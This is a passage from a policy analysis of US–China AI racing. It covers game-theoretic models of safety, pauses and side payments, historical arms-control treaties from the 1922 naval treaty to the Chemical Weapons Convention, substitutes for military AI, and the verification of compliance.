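A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95 per cent chance if m is 6.

When the two states can see each other's capabilities, they may compete less if the gap is wide, but cut safety to get ahead if it is narrow. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, openness reduces the risk of disaster when m is low and increases it when m is high. In the main comparison by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect reverses at an m of about 6.

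A close race is most dangerous in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the two states, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

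This suggests some caution about exchanging information on AI models, where the United States and China are only months apart. Proof that they were level might encourage both governments to rush if they believed the next model would settle their rivalry. The exchange would be more likely to help if they expected a long competition with no single decisive step.

### A prize that only the winner gets

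The illustrative model assumes that negotiators can set the leading state's edge at any level. This assumption fails if the first state to build some decisive AI system would dominate the other, because a treaty can delay the race to build that system but the two states cannot share the dominance that comes from winning it.

A large prize also magnifies small disagreements about the odds. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. The leader puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, so it expects to gain 40. The rival thinks the odds are even, so it expects no net gain or loss. Their expectations differ by 40, so the treaty would have to save the two states a combined 40. If the prize were 10, the same disagreement would require savings of only 4.

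*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier. In its model, two states each choose to race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) or to pause. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level, and both may then race even if they expect it to end in ruin. When one state is further ahead, it may prefer to pause, but its rival may keep racing in the hope of overtaking it. The outcome also depends on how much governments fear losing control of AI, which the paper treats as the most important variable.

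Another model suggests that competitors race more because of the prize for winning than because they are indifferent to the shared danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months. If racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share is smaller if the companies start to count the harm they do to each other before the contest is removed, and the average for the two orders is 65 per cent. The model covers companies rather than states, and its figures depend heavily on assumed inputs. But the result supports the idea that governments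 would find restraint easier if winning were worth less.

How much a state would win is disputed. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept any limit on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Ferguson, an investor with stakes in many AI companies, adds that Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies have similar ambitions.

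The long list of competitors is not very convincing, since Ferguson also says that Russia lags badly in every part of AI. The argument about the two leaders is stronger, but it depends on what they think AGI would bring. Winning would seem less valuable to them if they shared Fearon's view that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser.

### How the danger depends on who is ahead

The illustrative model also treats the amount of danger a treaty removes as fixed. In practice, that amount depends on how far apart the two sides are and how they respond to each other.

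Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets too far ahead of the safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Both companies race when the risk is low, and self-interest is enough to make them hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

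In this model, the leader's lead shrinks when it shows restraint. The leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits for either safety research or its competitor to catch up, while the competitor keeps racing. A leader that wants both safety and its lead therefore needs its competitor to stop too, which is a reason to want a treaty. Restraint is also harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

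A rival that stays behind may also be dangerous because it could gamble on unsafe technology. Stafford and colleagues model two states that can either deploy a risky military technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind tends not to gamble because it has little chance of winning. But a capable state that is only somewhat behind a hostile leader may use unsafe technology because it has no other way to win. In that case, the risk of disaster falls if the laggard catches up.

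*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This gives the theory some support, though the participants were volunteers, not governments.

If this applies to the United States and China, a treaty that froze China slightly behind would strongly tempt it to cheat. The treaty would therefore provide less safety than intended, and both countries might gain more from one that left the United States with a smaller lead.

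Making the technology safer could raise the total risk of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both wait. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the total risk, because both states would start to use a weapon they had previously held back as too dangerous. Further safety improvements would eventually bring the total risk down again.

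### Promises that weaken over time

A treaty that suits both sides today may not suit them in five years. Political scientists such as Robert Powell have argued that shifts in power undermine agreements, because a state that becomes stronger may break its promise. In the illustrative example with savings of 6, the rival would accept the leader having an edge of 7. But if the rival expects the leader to abandon the treaty and raise that edge to 12, it has little reason to sign.

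In AI, this can happen even if the visible gap stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while the follower is six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

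Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but one that the other side catches in time falls back to 1.0 because the race resumes. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating stops being profitable when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors do not have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But as the time available for a response shrinks, they have to look harder to keep the same chance. The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race to each country, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. In the main example, the necessary spending passes this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that the two countries never sign.

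These figures assume that the two countries have equal shares of strategic control. The pause preserves the existing division, so it is worth less to a follower with a smaller share, and in this model a larger lead makes the agreement more fragile. If the leader has 55 per cent instead of 50, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months, and at 60 per cent it lasts 2.9 months.

Near equality in technology can also prevent a deal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind in capability, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is too expensive for a deal to start.

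Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not a forecast. But the basic problem would arise with other numbers, as long as computing power keeps growing during the pause. Capping the number of chips as well as model capability might delay or prevent the problem, but it would burden civilian users more.

A leading state could also try to make its promises more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might do this without a treaty. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI systems should behave. The paper concedes that current training methods sometimes fail to make systems follow such documents, and that an agreement between several countries might allow stronger commitments. A rival would also have to trust the American government not to change the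 documents later.

### Paying the rival with technology

In the example of a freeze at 10, the leader has to pay the rival at least 2. Paying in money can fail for the same reason as other promises. If the leader pays everything at the start, the rival can keep the money and resume the race. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows while the rival stands still, until the rival is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A rival that expects this will leave the deal earlier, so the leader has less reason to begin it.

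Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a different incentive in *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, two states do AI research, and whichever first reaches an unknown threshold gets a transformative technology. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

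The leader is sure to reach the transformative technology first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research. Because the laggard does not fall further behind, it can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. That threat makes the leader's promise to share credible in some cases where a promise of money would not be.

Whether a deal is possible depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up or accept a deal. If the benefits are larger, it will keep racing without a deal no matter how far behind it is, and a deal may work only when the gap is moderate. In an example from Stafford and Trager, both sides accept a deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance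 of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

Higher stakes can make this kind of deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard becomes willing to cooperate however far behind it is, but the leader no longer finds it worthwhile to share. In their deal, the leader continues its own research and shares with its rival if the rival stops, so fear of losing gives the leader a reason to share. Roussel and colleagues, who find that a smaller prize makes restraint easier, instead study whether both states will pause.

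The deal can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would expose it. The laggard may still prefer to comply if the transformative technology is probably a long way off or if accidents are likely and damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over a discovery at regular intervals.

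Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their main historical case, treating civilian nuclear technology as what states received in exchange for signing. The case supports their argument less than they suggest, because access to that technology was probably not the main reason most states signed. A similar AI deal would also require a much larger concession than most NPT members made, because China would have to stop pursuing the most important technology while its companies were only months behind.

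It is also hard to sell technology that the buyer can get anyway. Gan's model of the pause implies that the follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That figure comes from the model's assumed catch-up time, not from data on China. But the more freely ideas spread, the less China would pay for American discoveries that were already a few months old.

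Advanced chips would be a more valuable offer, because China has more trouble obtaining them. Ferguson rejects proposals to relax US export controls in return for a treaty on AI safety. The main objection is that no one could verify compliance, because states can easily hide or falsify software and training data. Stafford and Trager's results suggest that some deals are possible despite imperfect monitoring, but do not show that this one would be.

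Chips would also help China's armed forces, so sending them would reduce the American lead. In the illustrative example, the United States could satisfy China by accepting an edge of 8 instead of 10. If it sent chips that reduced its edge to 8 and also brought China civilian benefits worth 2, China would get 0 from signing, compared with −2 from racing. The United States would get 14 from signing, compared with 12 from racing. Both would be better off, but the treaty would no longer preserve the whole lead.

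## Which limits great powers have accepted on their own weapons

Great powers have signed several treaties limiting their own weapons, and some restrained the side that was ahead. But in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this record offers much hope for a cap on AI, because they find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. If they are right, the leading states would probably refuse to limit the most useful kinds of military AI, even if a treaty preserved the leader's advantage.

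### What would refute the claim

A small state can give up a weapon when a great power has promised to defend it. A great power has no stronger state to protect it, and it does not trust a coalition of small states to make up for a missing weapon. It also tends to refuse inspectors who might learn its secrets. So it will give up a weapon only if something else can do the same job or the weapon works poorly.

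Emery-Xu and colleagues also think that limits on development are riskier than limits on deployment. If both sides have developed a weapon and one starts to deploy it, the other can soon do the same. But if one side has developed a weapon in secret, the other has to start research and testing when it is already behind.

A treaty would refute the claim if it bound at least two major powers, restricted the development of a weapon that worked, and left them with nothing to replace it. These conditions could make the claim irrefutable, because almost any weapon has a substitute if its job is described loosely enough, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a banned weapon was never much use. It is fairer to judge a weapon's usefulness and its substitutes by what officials believed when they signed.

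| Treaty | Who was ahead | What the parties gave up | What could do the job instead | The lead afterwards | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships afloat, US in shipbuilding | Battleships beyond a 5:5:3 ratio | Partly cruisers, submarines and aircraft | Held for about 14 years, then narrowed | Japan cheated on some ships, then left |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | US | Nuclear tests above ground and under water | Underground tests | Gone by 1972 | Mostly good |
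| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Probably US | All biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Passed to the Soviet Union | Massive Soviet cheating |
| SALT I, 1972 | Soviet Union in launchers, US in warheads | Extra missile launchers | More warheads on each missile | US lead in warheads shrank | Mostly good |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | US in technology | Nationwide missile defence | The threat of retaliation | US kept it | One serious Soviet violation; US left in 2002 |
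| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union in numbers | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and longer-range missiles | Disappeared | Russia cheated; US left in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Russia in tonnage | All chemical weapons | Explosives and nuclear weapons | Disappeared | Mostly good, with serious exceptions |

### Battleships in 1922

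In 1921 Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States was building ships that would have overtaken it within a few years. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy to keep up. The Washington Naval Treaty halted most battleship building for ten years. It fixed the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, points out that the Washington treaty also named the ships each navy had to scrap.

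The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest case to a treaty that preserves a lead over a rival, because Japan agreed to a battle fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that his country could not afford the race and would end up further behind without a treaty. In the illustrative model, Japan corresponds to a rival that expects a large American edge with or without a treaty.

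In return for accepting the United States' overall lead in ships, Japan got a promise that the United States would not fortify its bases in the western Pacific. This made Japan safer in the waters it cared about most, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that it gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's telegrams to its delegates and learned that the delegates could accept 60, so the American negotiators held out for 60. Few governments can count on knowing the least a rival will accept.

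The treaty counts somewhat against the claim about substitutes. American bombers had sunk a captured German battleship in a trial in July 1921, but most admirals still thought battleships would decide the next naval war, so they would not have called aircraft or cruisers a full replacement. The treaty is not a clear counterexample, however, because it capped a mature weapon that every party kept.

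The naval race shifted to cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. Maurer notes that Japan also cheated to gain an advantage. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By 1941 Japan's navy was roughly 70 per cent the size of the American one.

### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the ban as before it. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the parties kept developing new warheads.

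Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban would help the United States stay ahead. Underground tests were harder and more expensive, and the Soviet Union had less experience with them. But the ban did not preserve America's broader nuclear lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), introducing a book by the historian James Cameron, says the country went from nuclear superiority at the start of the 1960s to parity by 1972.

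The Biological Weapons Convention went much further by banning development, production and stockpiling. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had one of the world's most advanced programmes. He reportedly told a speechwriter that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to support their claim. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and British analysts thought at the time that the weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also suited the great powers because poorer states might have used biological weapons to make up for having no nuclear ones. The convention contains no inspection system, but the great powers signed it anyway because they did not think a violation would seriously threaten them.

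The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued after the ban. The United States therefore lost its lead in biological weapons, but this barely changed the overall military balance because both countries still had nuclear weapons. This is strong evidence for the claim, since officials named nuclear weapons as the substitute before they signed.

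### Selling a treaty as a way to stay ahead

McNamara's argument to the Senate was a common one. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each of which follows from a different theory of why wars start:

- Disarmament appeals to people who blame arms makers and military institutions. They want fewer weapons overall and will accept a modest treaty as a first step.
- Stability appeals to people who blame certain weapons, especially those that reward striking first. They want permanent limits on them.
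- Advantage appeals to people who blame certain states. They want treaties that keep those states weaker, and are willing to drop a treaty once it stops doing so.

A government usually needs support from more than one of these groups. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that a treaty could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

A rival has less obvious reasons to sign a treaty meant to keep it weaker. Maurer suggests that it might misjudge the terms, or that its leader might need a success at home. The two sides might also gain different things, as in 1922, or disagree about how the treaty will work out in the long run. The last possibility complicates the illustrative model. Optimism about the race makes a treaty harder to agree on, but if both sides are optimistic about the treaty itself, agreement is easier because each can expect to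 come out ahead.

The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, left the United States free to compete where it was ahead, but the Soviet Union later caught up there too. For five years from 1972, the agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the lower number because it had begun to put several warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not limit. But Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered the same technique. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with missiles that carried several warheads would be like.

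### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed alongside SALT I, is one of the two most likely counterexamples. An ABM system is designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each side two sites, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, so neither country could defend all its territory.

The Soviet Union already had some interceptors around Moscow, but according to Maurer, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better system. In 1969 Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites.

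Congress was reluctant to fund the system. The National Security Archive notes that opponents doubted such a complex system would work and expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles and warheads. The Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie in its favor. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two sites in the near future. They then supported a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to the same number of sites.

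The relevant lead in the illustrative model is the one Congress would pay for in 1970, which was much smaller than the one American engineers might have achieved. A leading state that could win an arms race may still want a treaty if its domestic politics will keep it from competing.

When Congress seemed likely to fund more sites, Laird and Packard wanted better terms. In 1971 American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, and later for two to one. The Pentagon then proposed thousands of small interceptors around American missile silos, while the Soviet Union would keep only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviets would accept nothing less than equality.

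The arms treaties of 1922 and 1972 are discouraging precedents for a treaty that would write an American lead over China into law. Japan accepted a lower naval limit than the United States and Britain in 1922 because it expected to lose an arms race. The Soviet Union had no such reason to accept a lower limit in 1972, because it had reached rough nuclear parity.

The Pentagon got some of what it wanted in less visible parts of the treaty. The United States could test interceptors at agreed ranges and research more exotic technologies as long as it did not test them. It could also withdraw on six months' notice. Supporters who wanted stability thought the treaty had permanently banned a dangerous technology, while those who wanted an American advantage thought it had delayed the Soviet Union until the United States was ready to build.

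In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, two major powers agreed to limit the development of a military technology, including versions that did not yet exist. The text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a promise not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. "Develop" covered only the later stages, because research short of testing remained legal. Emery-Xu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, though they also dismiss it on the grounds that ABM systems would not have changed the strategic balance.

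Submarines could replace missile defence as a way to protect a country's ability to retaliate, because an enemy could not easily find them. But only missile defence could shoot down missiles heading for New York or Moscow. The threat of retaliation might stop anyone from launching them, but it would not protect those cities if deterrence failed.

The other part of the claim, that the technology must be powerful, matters more here. Missile defence in 1972 was expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm it with extra warheads. The United States did not keep even the limited defences it was allowed. Congress refused to fund a site to defend Washington, and a 1974 agreement reduced each side to one site. The American site in North Dakota closed soon afterwards, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

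The Soviet Union seriously violated the treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but this one was far inland. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. In public, the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to an "open violation" in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Arms Control Wonk (2019) explains that Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to tear the radar down because he wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons.

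The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States thought missile defence had become worthwhile. President Clinton's government tried to renegotiate it, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal on 13 December 2001, just over a week after a third successful test of missile-defence components (PBS, 2001). He objected that the treaty "prevents us from developing effective defenses" against terrorists and hostile smaller states (White House, *President Discusses National Missile Defense*, 2001). When the withdrawal took effect, he said the next task was to develop and deploy those defences (Bush, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2002).

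The timing supports Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States, which held the lead, accepted the limit while the technology was weak and left when it became more promising. From the American point of view, the treaty preserved that lead by keeping the technology in the laboratory for 30 years. A government that feared falling behind in AI might find such a treaty tempting, but its rival would know that the United States withdrew from the last one.

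Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the Soviet Union got the better deal. In this account, Moscow used the treaty to hold back American technology and afterwards carried out its largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American weapons. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, concludes that arms control with Russia and China cannot work because they want to overturn the existing order rather than stabilise it.

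That build-up counts against the hope that limiting defences would make offensive missiles less necessary. But it does not show that the United States would have been safer without the treaty, since growing American defences would have given Soviet planners even more reason to build missiles.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the other likely counterexample, because the side with more weapons gave up more of them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also barred both countries from producing or flight-testing new ones.

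The Soviet Union had a strong military reason to accept these unequal cuts. Its missiles could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States, while American missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Moscow gave up a numerical lead to remove a threat to its own territory. Maurer notes that some observers think Gorbachev also made large concessions because he needed the domestic political benefits of an agreement.

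The treaty is therefore good evidence that states sometimes sign away a lead, but weak evidence against the claim about substitutes, because both countries could still put similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and hit the same targets with longer-range missiles. The treaty eliminated a whole category of weapons, for which supporters of disarmament praised it, but the category was narrow and only two countries gave it up.

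The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while relations between them were tense, and they reached agreement before the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was resolved. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) uses the treaty to show that rivals do not have to trust each other before they agree to limit weapons. The treaty is the best reply to Trachtenberg's view that hostile states cannot make useful arms treaties, because it removed more than 2,600 existing missiles.

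The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. In 2007, Russia had made a similar complaint about its own neighbours.

Russia did have a substitute for land-based missiles. In 2015 its warships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away, which the treaty allowed because they were launched from the sea. But launching from land is cheaper, and more useful to a country with long land borders. A substitute that is good enough when a state signs may seem less adequate 20 years later, especially if a third country keeps the banned weapon.

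### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, may fit the argument of Emery-Xu and colleagues less well than either missile treaty does. It bans development as well as possession, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. It also lets international inspectors into military and industrial sites, so great powers do not always refuse intrusive monitoring. Russia said it had destroyed its declared stocks by 2017, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023.

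Chemical weapons were useful, too. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, treats them as an exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons. CNAS explains that even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict breathing and vision and make them shoot less accurately. CNAS thinks most states have still held back because of the suffering gas causes and the fear that an enemy would use it too.

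The claim still holds when we consider what the great powers needed gas for. They could kill soldiers with explosives and deter a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Neither forces a whole army to fight in masks, as gas does, but no great power expected to lose a war without that effect. The convention suggests that great powers may give up a weapon they can replace only imperfectly when most people find it abhorrent.

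Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention has been imperfect. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on British soil in 2018. Egel and Vaynman point out that Syria's violations did not lead many other states to start using gas.

### Bans that the strongest states refused

The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the landmine and cluster munition bans, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban.

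The United States came closest to joining the landmine ban. Crootof thinks it might have signed if the other states had agreed to certain exceptions. In 2014 it promised to stop producing or acquiring the banned mines, but it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely. They have since left because they fear Russia and again see a use for mines.

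Crootof examined earlier bans to find out what made them succeed. States are more likely to agree to a ban, and to keep it, if:

1. the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
2. it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians;
3. it has little military value;
4. other means can achieve the same objective;
5. the ban is clear and narrow;
6. an earlier rule already covers the weapon or a similar one;
7. the public and campaign groups care about it;
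8. enough states commit to it, including those that make or use the weapon.

The fourth factor, a weaker form of the claim about substitutes, makes a ban more likely but is not strictly necessary. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is an example, because armies could keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Crootof also finds that most failed bans concerned weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, unique.

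The list of eight factors fits humanitarian bans better than the Cold War treaties. Missile defences did not cause unusual suffering, and the ABM Treaty was complicated. CNAS, which reviews the factors, adds that agreement is easier when only a few states have to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage complicated rules because there were only two of them and the rules applied in peacetime.

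CNAS found that limits allowing a weapon in some circumstances but not others often collapsed in war, including limits on submarine attacks on merchant ships and on the bombing of cities. A promise to involve humans in decisions that use AI has the same weakness, because the software remains in service and commanders may decide during a battle that the human is too slow.

### Whether any military use of AI has a substitute

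Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons is probably the military task for which AI is easiest to replace. Officers already make and transmit such decisions without AI, and submarines that can survive a first strike give them time to do so. A state that promised to keep AI out of the decision would lose little unless it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond.

Autonomous weapons that attack people have partial substitutes in artillery, infantry and human-piloted drones. Both sides in Ukraine fly some of these drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect. The cable limits the drone's range. Each drone also needs a pilot, so they are poor replacements for a large swarm, particularly in a country short of soldiers.

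Some defensive weapons are harder to replace. Crootof argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons were already doing things nothing else could, especially where a human would react too slowly. Guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship are the standard example. A ban could exempt them, though Crootof warned that enough exemptions would defeat much of the ban's purpose. Of the eight factors Crootof considered, only the strength of the public campaign clearly favoured a ban. The other seven were inconclusive or weighed against one.

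Without AI, a state would need many human analysts to sift intelligence. They may do as well as AI on a single image, but they cannot keep up with thousands of hours of drone video. Human hackers can search for flaws in software, but they are also slower, so a state that gave up AI for this would find fewer of the flaws in its own systems. The state with the best models would lose the most from a limit on either use.

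General-purpose AI models are the hardest case, because they can serve all these purposes and others that nobody has thought of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the computing power used in training, because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The 35,000-ton limit on battleships likewise restricted something measurable in place of fighting power, but the admirals of 1922 had a fair idea of what a bigger battleship could do. Crootof finds that states want to know exactly what they are giving up before they ratify a ban, and they cannot know that when the limit applies to future models.

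The nuclear treaties may be a poor model for AI for another reason, although *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy a satisfactory template. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their long-range arsenals because each extra warhead had become less valuable. Once a country could retaliate after any attack, another hundred warheads changed little. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point. If each improvement keeps bringing a large military benefit, a cap will become harder to accept over time.

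If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already give the United States and China a substitute for AI in deterring an invasion. Nixon could give up biological weapons for much the same reason. But nuclear threats are not credible against hacking or in a limited drone war near Taiwan, so they would not make up for weakness there. They would also lose much of their value if AI helped an enemy find submarines or disable the systems that transmit launch orders. A ban on cyberattacks against those systems might be a useful first agreement, because governments that trusted their nuclear deterrent would have less to fear from limits on AI.

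## Whether compliance could be checked without giving away the lead

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and that evidence might reveal the secrets behind either country's lead. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A state that lets its rival look closely enough can almost always prove that it is not cheating, but it may lose more from what the inspectors see than it gains from the treaty.

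### How much inspectors can safely learn

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might secretly arm. That state can stay closed, leaving the other to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. A deal spares both states an arms race or a war, but it has to meet two requirements.

Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), but inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack or to build the right weapons than keep the deal (the security requirement).

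Let S be what the deal saves the two states together, k the cost of trying to cheat, and G what a successful cheat gains compared with having no deal. Let λ be the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone can respond, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out discounting and some smaller adjustments, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

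The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If R is the military value of what the inspecting state learns, the security requirement is roughly

R ≤ S − (λG − k).

The deal has to give the inspected state at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, so R can be at most what is left.

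Suppose that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If an attempt to cheat has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, monitoring has to expose at least 22 per cent of attempts, and inspectors can safely learn secrets worth up to 7. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, monitoring has to expose at least 63 per cent, and the secrets can be worth only up to 3. Faster cheating therefore raises the share of attempts that monitoring has to expose and lowers the value of the secrets that inspectors can safely learn. This is a problem for limits on software, which a state can change much faster than it can build a ship.

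If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, R would be zero. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and between enemies who expected each other to cheat. The prospects for a deal therefore depend largely on what other secrets a state keeps in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

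Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, who lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

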